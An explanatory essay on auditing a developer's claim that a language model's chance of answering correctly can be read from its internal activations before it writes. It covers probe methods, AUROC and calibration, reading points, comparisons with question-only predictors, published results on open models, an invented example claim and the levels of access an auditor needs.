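# Testing a developer's claim that a model's confidence can be read before it answers

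## The claim, and how to state it so that a test can fail

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, and the answer is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. Some researchers and developers hold that the numbers inside the model, after it has processed the question and before it has written anything, can be used to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A product with such a signal could pass a hard question to a stronger model, or warn its user, without first generating a bad answer. Customers and regulators have no easy way to check that a product has this signal, because a confidence figure beside an answer looks the same whether it came from the model's internals beforehand, from the finished answer, or from a rough guess at how hard the question looked.

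The idea in its present form goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues from the AI developer Anthropic. They added an extra output to a language model and trained that output to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know", meaning that the model will answer a given question correctly. They read the estimate at the last token of the question, without showing the model a proposed answer. (A token is a piece of text, roughly a short word or part of a longer one.) They noted in a footnote that such an output might learn how hard a question is in general and nothing about the particular model.

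In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) complained that AI companies' ethics principles were not binding and that outsiders often could not tell whether the companies followed them. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. Such claims do not require mathematical proof. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a profession of outside auditors who would check leading developers' safety and security claims with secure access to non-public information.

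"Our model can tell beforehand when it will be wrong" is not yet a testable claim, because it is hard to say what would count against it.

### From the question to the first token

The software that runs a model cuts the prompt (the question plus any instructions around it) into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the list at every position, using only the lists at that position and earlier ones. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt.

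At the end of prefill, the model converts the top-layer activations at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens as the first output token and appends it to the text. The model then computes activations for the new position, and the cycle repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end.

A pre-generation score is a number computed from the activations at the end of prefill and offered as the chance that the coming answer will be right. It is available only slightly before the answer begins, since the same pass through the layers also produces the first token. But it doesn't depend on the answer, because no position in the model uses information from later positions. The activations at the end of the prompt therefore stay the same whatever the model writes next, and anyone who has the model's weights (the fixed numbers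 that training produced) can recompute them from the prompt alone.

Chat software wraps the user's text in a template, so a prompt usually ends with tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, searched across these closing tokens and the model's layers for the spot that best predicted success. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used the final token of the question. Both spots come before any output, but a score built for one may not work at the other.

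Researchers reduce thousands of activations to one number with a probe, a small model, often linear, that they train to predict something from those activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds. They gave questions to openly available models, stored the activations before the models answered, and marked the answers against a key. They averaged the activations over the questions that the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. Someone with access to the model's internals computes this score without asking the model how confident it is. Because the direction comes from a particular set of questions with known answers, any peculiarity of those questions can affect the score.

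### Good ranking, bad odds

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well the score ranks questions the model answers correctly above those it answers wrongly. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random correctly answered question scores higher than a random wrongly answered one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the score matches the observed frequency of correct answers. If a score is well calibrated, the model correctly answers 80% of the questions scored 0.8.

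Suppose a model answers five of ten questions correctly, and a probe gives those five a score of 0.95 and the other five a score of 0.90. Every correctly answered question outranks every wrongly answered one, so AUROC is 1. But about 90% of the answers scored 0.90 should be correct, and none are. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similarly scored answers, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.475, because half the answers are in a group with a gap of 0.05 and half are in a group with a gap of 0.90. If the probe instead gave all ten questions a score of 0.5, its calibration would be perfect but its AUROC would be 0.5.

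A confidence score can rank questions well and still give inaccurate probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic questions very well (AUROC 0.928). But its Brier score, a measure of squared error that also reflects how accurate the probabilities are, was 0.194, where 0 is perfect and 0.25 is chance. After training on a wider mix of tasks that included arithmetic, the Brier score fell to 0.042.

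The probe in *No Answer Needed* does not produce probabilities at all. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left the score as a position along a line, with no fixed scale, and judged it by ranking only. A developer who wants to print "80%" next to a question has to add a conversion from score to frequency, and the conversion can be wrong while the ranking is fine. For users the conversion may matter more. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, a piece from the university's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes a model that announces 95 percent confidence and is right half the time, which leaves its users with no reason to seek a second opinion. (That model writes its confidence into its output, so the figure is not a pre-generation score.)

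### Six statements in one sentence

A press release might state the claim loosely as "Our model knows how likely it is to be right before it answers." This sentence combines six statements. One of them requires a comparison with a question-only predictor, which is a model that predicts success from the text of the question, without access to the audited model's activations. Some papers call this predictor an assessor.

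| Part | Statement to test | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Questions that the model answers correctly tend to score higher than questions that it answers wrongly | On new questions, AUROC falls clearly short of the promised figure |
| Calibration | Answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, and so on along the scale | Across groups of similarly scored answers, score and accuracy differ on average by more than the tolerance |
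| Earliness | The score exists before the first output token and depends on nothing that the model writes | The score for one and the same prompt changes with the answer that follows, or the code needs output tokens to compute it |
| Internal origin | The activations improve the prediction beyond what the question's text allows | A question-only predictor does as well |
| Identity | The score comes from the version that customers use, and concerns that version's answers | The deployed service gives scores or answers that the tested model does not reproduce |
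| Scope | All of this holds throughout the stated domain | It fails on some ordinary part of that domain |

Any one of these can be false while the other five are true. For example, scores that all lie between 0.6 and 0.8 can match the observed frequencies and easily beat a question-only predictor, but still rank questions too poorly for the advertised use. Calibrated scores in that range cannot give an AUROC above about 0.62, and the developer promised 0.80. Calibration can be the only failure if the developer fitted the conversion to probabilities on a set with too many easy questions. The scores then tend to be too high, but the order of the questions doesn't change.

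A failure of earliness is easy to miss because it makes the other figures look better. A score that uses the first few words of the answer has more information than one that uses only the question, so it will probably rank answers better and be better calibrated.

The claim of internal origin has to be stated as a comparison with a predictor that has no access to the model. The activations at the end of prefill follow entirely from the prompt, the weights and the settings, so they cannot contain facts about the question that its text lacks. They may contain information about how this model handles this question, which is what the developer claims to read. But if a domain mixes capital cities with the birth years of minor officials, nearly every model will do well on the capitals and badly on the birth years. A probe that has learned only to distinguish the two kinds of question will then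 show good AUROC and calibration, even when it is read before the answer and tested on the developer's own model. A predictor without access to the model could do the same.

Identity fails when the developer tests one version of the model and serves another. All the figures may be true of a full-precision research copy while customers get a compressed one. Cactus, which publishes small models with a confidence score for use on phones and laptops, acknowledges this problem in its documentation. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, compressing the model to four bits per weight lowers accuracy to 0.28 and moves the probe's AUROC toward 0.5.

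A score can pass on average over the whole domain and still fail on part of it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a direction learned from trivia carried over to other factual questions but not to school mathematics problems. A claim that the resulting score works for "questions" in general would therefore be false, even though the score works for trivia.

### Before which output?

For a model that answers immediately, "before output" has one meaning. But many current models first write a long chain of reasoning, and the product may hide some or all of it from the user. For these models, "before output" could mean before the first reasoning token, before the first token the user sees, or before the final answer. The earliest and latest of these points can be thousands of tokens apart.

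Published work uses several of these reading points. Lugoloobi and colleagues stayed within the chat template. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the template runs up to the tag that opens the reasoning, so their score does not depend on any reasoning text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also reads at the last token before the reasoning, which is the colon after an instruction to think step by step. But its probe predicts whether the model will answer yes or no, and a developer who can predict the answer has not shown whether it is correct.

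*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct from activations 48 tokens into the reasoning. This can fairly be called "before the answer" if the model has not already answered by then. The author built a detector to exclude cases where it had, and finalized the detector before generating any data. It still missed answers under a bold heading, and 15 of the 412 supposedly answer-free texts stated an answer within those 48 tokens. A tester therefore has to check by hand that the model has not answered before the probe's reading, which the press release takes for granted.

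Reading the activations later brings a worse problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes for a model's coming decision at four points in its reasoning. Up to three-quarters of the way through, AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically no better than the 0.631 available from text alone. At the end it rose to 0.976, but by then the activations may simply contain what the model has just written. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) uses a puzzle task in which a small model weighs several named candidates. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, a probe recovered that answer 18% of the time, which is chance. One token before, it recovered the answer 86% of the time. At the token just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could recover that name 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time. A late probe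 may therefore detect little more than the next word. With a different model, task and type of probe, however, the final answer was easier to recover than the next candidate, and Han and colleagues could not say which of the changes was responsible.

These last two experiments concern what a model decides, not how likely the decision is to be right, so they do not refute any confidence score. They do give an auditor reason not to treat the reading points as interchangeable. A score read at the end of hidden reasoning can still warn the user before any output appears, but it saves no computation, and it is evidence about finished reasoning, unlike a score read before the reasoning begins. Developers have some reason to move the reading point later, since Lugoloobi and colleagues found that prediction from the prompt alone gets weaker as a model reasons for longer. Unless the developer names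 another point, the sensible default is the strictest one, before the first hidden or visible token.

### A rate of success, not a single outcome

Most deployed models choose their tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When it is above zero, a model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The score should therefore predict how often the model answers that question correctly. If it does so 60% of the time, the correct score is 0.6, even though each single answer is either right or wrong.

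Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used repeated answers to estimate how often the model was right, drawing 50 per question for their smaller models and 5 for a larger one that cost more to run. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this variation between answers by setting the temperature to zero, and noted that at any higher setting the labels contain randomness that no probe can remove.

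That randomness limits how high AUROC can go. Suppose the model answers half the test questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, and a score gives each question its exact rate. No better score is possible. But if the auditor draws one answer per question, the expected AUROC is only 0.70, because the model gets some questions in the 90% group wrong and some in the 60% group right. A promise of 0.80 would fail on these questions even with the best possible probe. Kadavath and colleagues computed AUROC differently, counting a question as known if more than half of its sampled answers were right. Under their rule, every question in this example counts as known, so AUROC is undefined because there are no unknown questions to compare them with.

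The prediction target also changes if the product draws several answers and returns the most common one, or if success means that at least one of five attempts is right. Lugoloobi and colleagues treated these as distinct targets and used separate probes. If the claim doesn't specify which rule defines "correct", the developer can pick one afterwards.

### What developers have said, and an invented claim to work with

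A few general web searches found no developer that has made the full claim about a deployed model. This is weak evidence that none has, because the searches did not cover the news or each large laboratory by name. They also did not cover outside audits, so they are no evidence about whether any exist.

The nearest thing they found is Cactus Hybrid, a version of Google's small open model Gemma 4 E2B with an added probe. Every response comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a low score can send the question to a bigger model. In *Show HN*, Cactus's launch post on the forum Hacker News, HenryNdubuaku reported the company's own figures, an average AUROC of 0.814 over 12 held-out benchmarks, against 0.549 for a common alternative based on how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Cactus's product page says the probe reads the model "while it answers", and HenryNdubuaku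 says in a reply under the launch post that it runs on complete output. A hasty reader could still take the headline, which says that Cactus "taught Gemma 4 to know when it's wrong", as a claim of foresight. The company claims discrimination from internal activations but not earliness, so an auditor who marked it down for lacking earliness would be testing a claim it never made.

Mila, a research institute, comes closer on timing. According to its *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, monitoring a model's internal activations makes it possible to predict a hallucination (a confident falsehood) "even before it generates an output". That sentence specifies when the prediction is made and what it is based on, but gives no product, domain or error rate.

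So the worked example has to be an invention. Norvale is an invented developer, Norvale-2 is its invented model, and this is the invented claim:

> On short factual questions in English, the pre-generation score for Norvale-2, release 2.4, has an AUROC of at least 0.80 and a calibration error of at most 0.05. Its AUROC is at least 0.05 higher than that of a question-only predictor.

The thresholds are illustrative and don't come from any standard. Calibration error here means ECE, and "pre-generation" means before the first token of any kind. The claim includes all six parts. The release number identifies the model, the phrase about short factual questions sets the scope, and the three thresholds cover discrimination, calibration and internal origin. The internal-origin threshold can require a higher AUROC than the discrimination threshold. If a question-only predictor reaches 0.78 on the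 test, the hypothetical score needs 0.83 to show internal origin, so an AUROC of 0.81 would meet the discrimination threshold but miss the internal-origin one.

### What to fix in writing first

Even the invented claim leaves enough unspecified that two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts. Before anyone runs a question through the model, the developer and the auditor need to agree in writing on the following.

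- The version: the exact release, its numerical precision, and whether the service ever hands questions to another model under the same name.
- The settings: temperature, reasoning effort, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the token at which the score is read, and whether the product adds search results to the prompt. Search can change everything. Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 and got a P(IK) of 18%. With the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed in front of the question, it rose to 78%.
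- The domain, with examples of what falls inside and outside. "Short factual question" should probably exclude requests such as "name a composite integer between 1 and 100", an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans: a model that picks numbers at random succeeds about three times in four.
- The grading rule: who or what decides that an answer is correct, how many answers to draw per question, and what to do with a right answer in an unexpected form. Kadavath and colleagues graded trivia by comparing strings of characters, and put ten worked examples in front of each question largely so that the model would keep to the format.
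- The tolerances, meaning the largest errors at which the claim still counts as true.
- Refusals and answers of "I don't know".

The last item, how refusals are counted, can by itself decide whether the claim passes. Suppose the invented model gets 1,000 questions, answers 700 correctly and 200 wrongly, and declines 100. The score ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 and puts every declined question at the bottom. That placement is plausible, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that "I don't know" answers correlate strongly with their probe's score. If the auditor leaves the refusals out, AUROC is 0.75 and the claim fails. If the auditor counts them as wrong answers, AUROC rises to 0.83 and the claim passes. Either rule is defensible if the auditor chooses it before seeing the result.

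The developer should not set all these terms alone. Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 proposal, want auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria themselves, rather than only confirm those the company preselected. It also matters who holds the record of these terms. Han and colleagues fixed their thresholds before fitting any probe and logged every later amendment with a time stamp. Because the log was internal, they call their analyses pre-specified rather than preregistered. An audit can improve on this by lodging a dated copy with a third party before testing begins.

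## What studies find when confidence is read before the answer

An auditor can judge whether a developer's figures are plausible by comparing them with researchers' measurements of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The most useful comparison is *No Answer Needed*, in which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their simple probe, read at the end of the question, to six models and six sets of questions.

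### One direction in six models

The models have between 7 and 70 billion weights and belong to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each one, the researchers first chose a layer, using 10,000 questions set aside for this step alone from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions. They computed the score from every second layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the larger ones, and kept the layer whose score best ranked questions held back from the computation. Scores from early layers ranked questions poorly, and the gains from using later layers levelled off around the middle of the model. The chosen layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

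To put the score in symbols, write h for the list of activations that a new question produces at the chosen layer, μ_right for the average list over questions that the model answered correctly, and μ_wrong for the average over the others. Then:

> w = μ_right − μ_wrong
>
> μ = (μ_right + μ_wrong) / 2
>
> score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the direction w, and μ is the point halfway between the two averages. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A positive score means the activations lie closer to the average for right answers than the average for wrong ones. It doesn't mean the model is more likely to be right than wrong, because the halfway point doesn't depend on how common right answers are.

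The researchers computed the direction from four-fifths of the remaining trivia questions, tested it on the other fifth, and did this five times. They then applied the trivia direction to five other sets of questions. Three sets each ask for one kind of fact: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, or which country won a given Olympic event. The fourth contains simple sums, and the fifth is GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics word problems.

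For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also trained predictors that saw only the question. An OpenAI model turned each question into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and two standard methods, logistic regression and boosted decision trees, learned from those numbers to predict whether a given language model would answer correctly. Like the direction, these predictors were trained only on trivia. The table gives each method's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the range of the direction's AUROC across all six models.

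| Test questions | Direction | Logistic regression on the question | Boosted trees on the question | Stated confidence | Direction, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.580 | 0.734–0.826 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.608 | 0.694 | 0.732–0.880 |
| Notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.594 | 0.680–0.825 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.501 | 0.665 | 0.586–0.770 |
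| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.913 | 0.782–0.858 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.543 | 0.598 | 0.499–0.601 |

For the 70B model, the direction ranks city questions better than the trivia questions it came from. On simple arithmetic, asking the model how confident it is works even better. Only the 70B model shows this result, since the stated confidence of the other five models reached at most 0.623 on the same sums.

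The direction was already usable with about 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched the direction computed from the full set of 48,540. Training took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. A developer can therefore build such a score with little data and computing time, and so can an auditor who has the activations and wants to rebuild it.

Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt pressed them for an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong, and those questions had low scores, below those of questions the model attempted and got wrong. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while one of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. The score seems to be high for famous people, whether or not the model gets the year right.

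### Against predictors that see only the question

A question-only predictor can also pick up on fame. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write in the abstract on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that their directions outperform black-box baselines. Among those baselines, the direction beats both question-only predictors in 23 of the 24 pairings of a model with a new set of factual questions or simple sums, excluding GSM8K.

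On TriviaQA itself, the result is the opposite. Logistic regression on the question beats the direction for five of the six models, and boosted trees beat it for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. The paper's main results table shows only logistic regression, which is the better of the two on most new domains. The figures for boosted trees are in an appendix.

Whether the invented Norvale claim holds up could depend on which question-only predictor is used for comparison. The claim promises an AUROC of 0.80 and a lead of 0.05 over such a predictor. If Norvale-2 performed exactly like Llama 3.3 70B on TriviaQA, its AUROC of 0.826 would meet the first threshold. Its lead of 0.067 over logistic regression would also pass the test of internal origin, but it would fail that test against boosted trees, which it would trail by 0.027. An AUROC of 0.80 is itself ambitious for trivia, since only one other model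 in the study reached it (Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.804).

These comparisons could be unfair to either method. The researchers used a deliberately crude probe to test whether a single direction is enough, and a more flexible probe might beat the boosted trees. On the new domains, however, the question-only predictors had not been trained on any questions about cities or Olympic events. An auditor testing a claim about a stated domain would train the rival predictor on questions from that domain, and this study doesn't show how the direction would then compare.

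The study has other limits that bear on a commercial claim. Each model answered each question once, at temperature zero, so the study did not measure how often a model would get the same question right over repeated attempts. All six models are open, and only one has more than 32 billion weights. The researchers chose the layer to read in each model using only trivia questions. When they picked the layer separately for each dataset, Llama 3.3 70B's AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.979 on simple arithmetic and from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K. A poorly chosen layer can therefore hide a signal, and a developer who chooses the layer after seeing the test results can make a signal look stronger than it is.

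### Scores read slightly later

Three further studies read the activations after the model has begun to write, so none meets the strict sense of "before output", although two read them within a few tokens of the start.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on activations at the first output token of six open models. It predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the answer would be correct. This is close to the strict sense but doesn't meet it, because activations at an output token depend on which token the software picked. Some of the features they tried, such as how highly each layer ranked the chosen token, can't be computed until the software has picked it.

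The 75% figure should also be compared with a baseline. On TriviaQA, always guessing the more common outcome is right between 56.5% and 73.5% of the time, depending on the model. The best classifier built directly on activations reached 78.5% for Gemma 2 9B, against a baseline of 73.5%, and 78.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, against a baseline of 56.7%. A developer could advertise "over 75% accuracy" in either case, although the classifier beat the baseline by 5 percentage points for Gemma and 21.5 for Qwen.

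In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, 1,500 competition mathematics problems, half of them easy and half hard. After the model had generated four reasoning tokens, a linear probe predicted whether it would succeed with an AUROC of 0.84. The AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on which half a problem came from would already reach an AUROC of about 0.77 on the full set. Much of the 0.84 therefore comes from mixing easy and hard problems. The figures within each half are better evidence that the probe detects more than that split.

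Four tokens can hardly contain any mathematics, so most of the information the probe used was probably already available at the end of the prompt. David did not take a reading there, which would have settled the question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* measured confidence later than the other studies, after 48 tokens. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token. A probe on a 2.6-billion-weight model reached an AUROC of 0.758 on logic puzzles, among answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The baseline, which used the model's own token probabilities, reached 0.515. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimate is rough. The author then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added simple facts about each one to the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline reached 0.681, and the activations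 alone reached 0.683. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from just below zero to 0.109.

The author also compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens did as well, and the probe's success came mostly from pairs in which the wrong answer arrived sooner. On GSM8K, the same comparison gave 53%, which is consistent with chance.

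A pre-generation score is the same for every answer to the same prompt, so it cannot tell a good attempt at that prompt from a bad one. An auditor should therefore not count a late probe's gains from making that distinction as support for Norvale's claim.

A limit on answer length can distort all such results. In the looped-model study, 60.6% of the model's answers to a set of GSM8K problems counted as correct when it had to stop after 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong at the lower limit were unfinished. David stopped his models at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, and his probe may partly predict whether the model will finish in time.

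### Mathematics is no longer a blank

The direction in *No Answer Needed* was useless on GSM8K, but more recent results don't support the conclusion that no score read before the answer works for mathematics. Two features of the original experiment also make its failure less general than it looks.

The first is that the models did badly. They answered between 10.7% and 44.3% of the GSM8K problems correctly, while Lugoloobi and colleagues got 68.7% from a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion weights. The most likely explanation is that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models gave a number without first writing out their working. Most people who use a model for mathematics let it write out the steps.

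The other is that the direction came from trivia questions. When the researchers computed it from GSM8K questions instead, it correctly predicted whether the model would solve a problem 65% to 67% of the time. The trivia direction was right only 50% of the time, so it missed some signal that was there.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) let the models reason in writing but read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the models had generated any text. They trained small neural networks on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to predict whether the answer would be right, using three sets of mathematics problems. The networks' accuracy ranged from 60% to 76.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, since right and wrong answers were equally common. The question-only predictor was BERT, an older language model given only the text of the prompt, and its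 accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 69.1%.

The activations did better on every set, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test questions per set, the smallest of those leads may be due to chance. The grading adds more noise. GPT-4o mini marked all the Mistral answers, and people who checked its marks on Llama's answers disagreed with 5% to 9% of those they checked. Afzal and colleagues also stopped the models at 512 tokens.

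*LLMs Encode Their Failures* has the strongest strict results on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.845 on MATH, a varied set of competition problems, and 0.784 on GSM8K. They also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable reasoning effort. For this model, the probe predicts whether the most common of five answers will be correct.

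| Test set | Test questions | Model's accuracy, low to high effort | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC (school competition) | 2,975 | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition) | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

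Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the average across MATH, GSM8K and AIME falls from 0.78 to 0.64 as effort rises, but the AIME figure at high effort is based on two wrong answers. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The same two answers account for a second finding, that a more flexible probe recovers much of the loss at high effort. On MATH and GSM8K, the flexible probe did worse than the linear one.

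A real decline remains on AMC, where the test set is large and the model still makes plenty of mistakes, but there is none on MATH. So more reasoning makes success harder to predict on some problems, and nobody has shown which ones. An auditor testing a reasoning model needs results at each effort setting the service offers.

The rival predictor in this study was weak because it used only which words occur in the problem. Even so, it reached 0.783 on MATH at high effort, against the probe's 0.855. A predictor that used more of the information in the question might close that gap. The looped-model study gives a reason to suspect this, at least for logic puzzles. Its activations at the end of the prompt predicted little beyond difficulty, and adding them to a baseline of token probabilities and facts about the puzzle raised AUROC from 0.681 to 0.709. The model is small and unusual, so this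 result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the claim.

On programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91 for two small coding models that solved about 15% of the tasks. For gpt-oss-20b, which solved over 75%, the AUROC was around 0.7.

A developer with a probe trained on varied competition problems could therefore plausibly claim an AUROC of about 0.85 on similar problems. On school word problems, 0.65 to 0.78 is more realistic. None of these studies supports the claim that a score trained on trivia also works for mathematics. The newer work trained its probes on mathematics and did not repeat the test that failed in 2025.

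### Moving a score to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also computed a separate direction from each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five. Every direction worked tolerably well on its own dataset. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly unrelated to one another, with cities and notable people as a partial exception. The researchers concluded that some of these directions had captured cues specific to a dataset rather than correctness. The trivia direction transferred best, which they attribute to the variety of the trivia questions. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest number of successful transfers.

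Training on varied questions seems to help within mathematics too. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, a probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on MATH scored 0.692 on GSM8K, as good as a probe trained on GSM8K itself. The probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.656 on MATH, against 0.860 for the one trained on MATH. But for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe trained on MATH scored only 0.515 on GSM8K, close to guessing.

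Probes trained on trivia also don't always transfer well to other tasks. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes for a different target, whether a model will endorse its own answer when it checks it, and reads them too late to count as pre-generation. A probe trained to judge how two sentences relate reached 0.934 on trivia, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task. Successful transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence of transfer in the other, and an auditor has to test every domain that the claim names.

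One model's activations may even help predict another's. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) uses the prompt, before any output, to forecast a model's average activations during its answer. Activations from Qwen2.5-7B forecast those of two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, almost as well as the newer models' own activations did. The paper tests whether the forecasts help predict behaviours such as deception, but does not test correctness. If the same were true of correctness, a developer could compute a fairly good confidence score from a different model from the one that answers.

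### From ranking to probability

*No Answer Needed* gives no calibration figures, but its results suggest how calibration could fail in a new domain. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned the score into a yes-or-no prediction by fixing a cut-off on the training data. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but predictions using the trivia cut-off were right exactly 50% of the time. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.842 and 51.5% of predictions were correct. The scores still ranked questions well in the new domain, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. A conversion from score to probability fitted on trivia could be wrong for the same reason.

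Lugoloobi and colleagues converted their scores to probabilities, with a standard method fitted on held-back questions, but they report no calibration error. Most of the available figures come from later readings. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe reads Qwen3-14B after it has finished reasoning and just before it answers. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the probe's calibration error was 0.075, against 0.661 for the confidence the model stated in words. But the model answered only 6.6% of these questions correctly, so a constant score of 0.066 would have had no calibration error. With a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the probe's AUROC on the same questions was 0.628.

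*What Am I Missing?* (2026) also tests a probe that reads some generated text. On mathematics, its Brier score improves from 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion weights to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. How good these scores are depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 85% of the time, assigning every answer a confidence of 0.85 already gives a Brier score of 0.128.

Of these studies, only the one by Kadavath and colleagues measured the error of a probability read before any output, using Anthropic's 2022 models. Norvale promises a calibration error of at most 0.05 for a current model, which the published work on open models has not yet shown.

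## Choosing the level of access

These figures come from work on open models, where researchers could read every activation. An auditor of a commercial model starts with the access customers get and has to negotiate for more. How much to ask for depends on which parts of the claim are in dispute, since some can be tested with an ordinary account.

Writers on audits usually sort access into three grades. Black-box access covers outputs only, grey-box access adds intermediate values such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers activations, weights and architecture. Outside-the-box access is separate and covers documents, code, training data, logs and conversations with staff. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access,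 and independent researchers and users have black-box access.

These grades are too coarse for testing a confidence claim. The developer's score is itself an output, but whether the auditor can see it makes a large difference. White-box access covers both activations that the developer emails and activations that the auditor copies from the running model, and the emailed activations are much weaker evidence.

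### What each kind of access can settle

The table lists seven kinds of access. Each row includes the access in the rows above it, except the last, which shows what the auditor can do with the probe's training records alone. "Refute" means the auditor can show that the statement is false but not that it is true. "Open" means the auditor can do neither.

| Access | Discrimination | Calibration | Earliness | Internal origin | Identity | Scope |
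|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Refute, rarely | Open | Open | Open | Refute, rarely | Refute, rarely |
| Answers and the developer's score | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute | Refute | Refute, rarely | Refute or support |
| Token probabilities | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute | Refute | Refute | Refute or support |
| Activations that the developer computes | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute; support on trust | Refute; support on trust | Refute; support on trust | Refute or support |
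| Activations that the auditor extracts | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute or support |
| Weights | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute or support | Refute or support |
| Training records of the probe, alone | Open | Open | Refute | Refute | Refute | Open |

Support for scope extends only to the statements that the same row can support.

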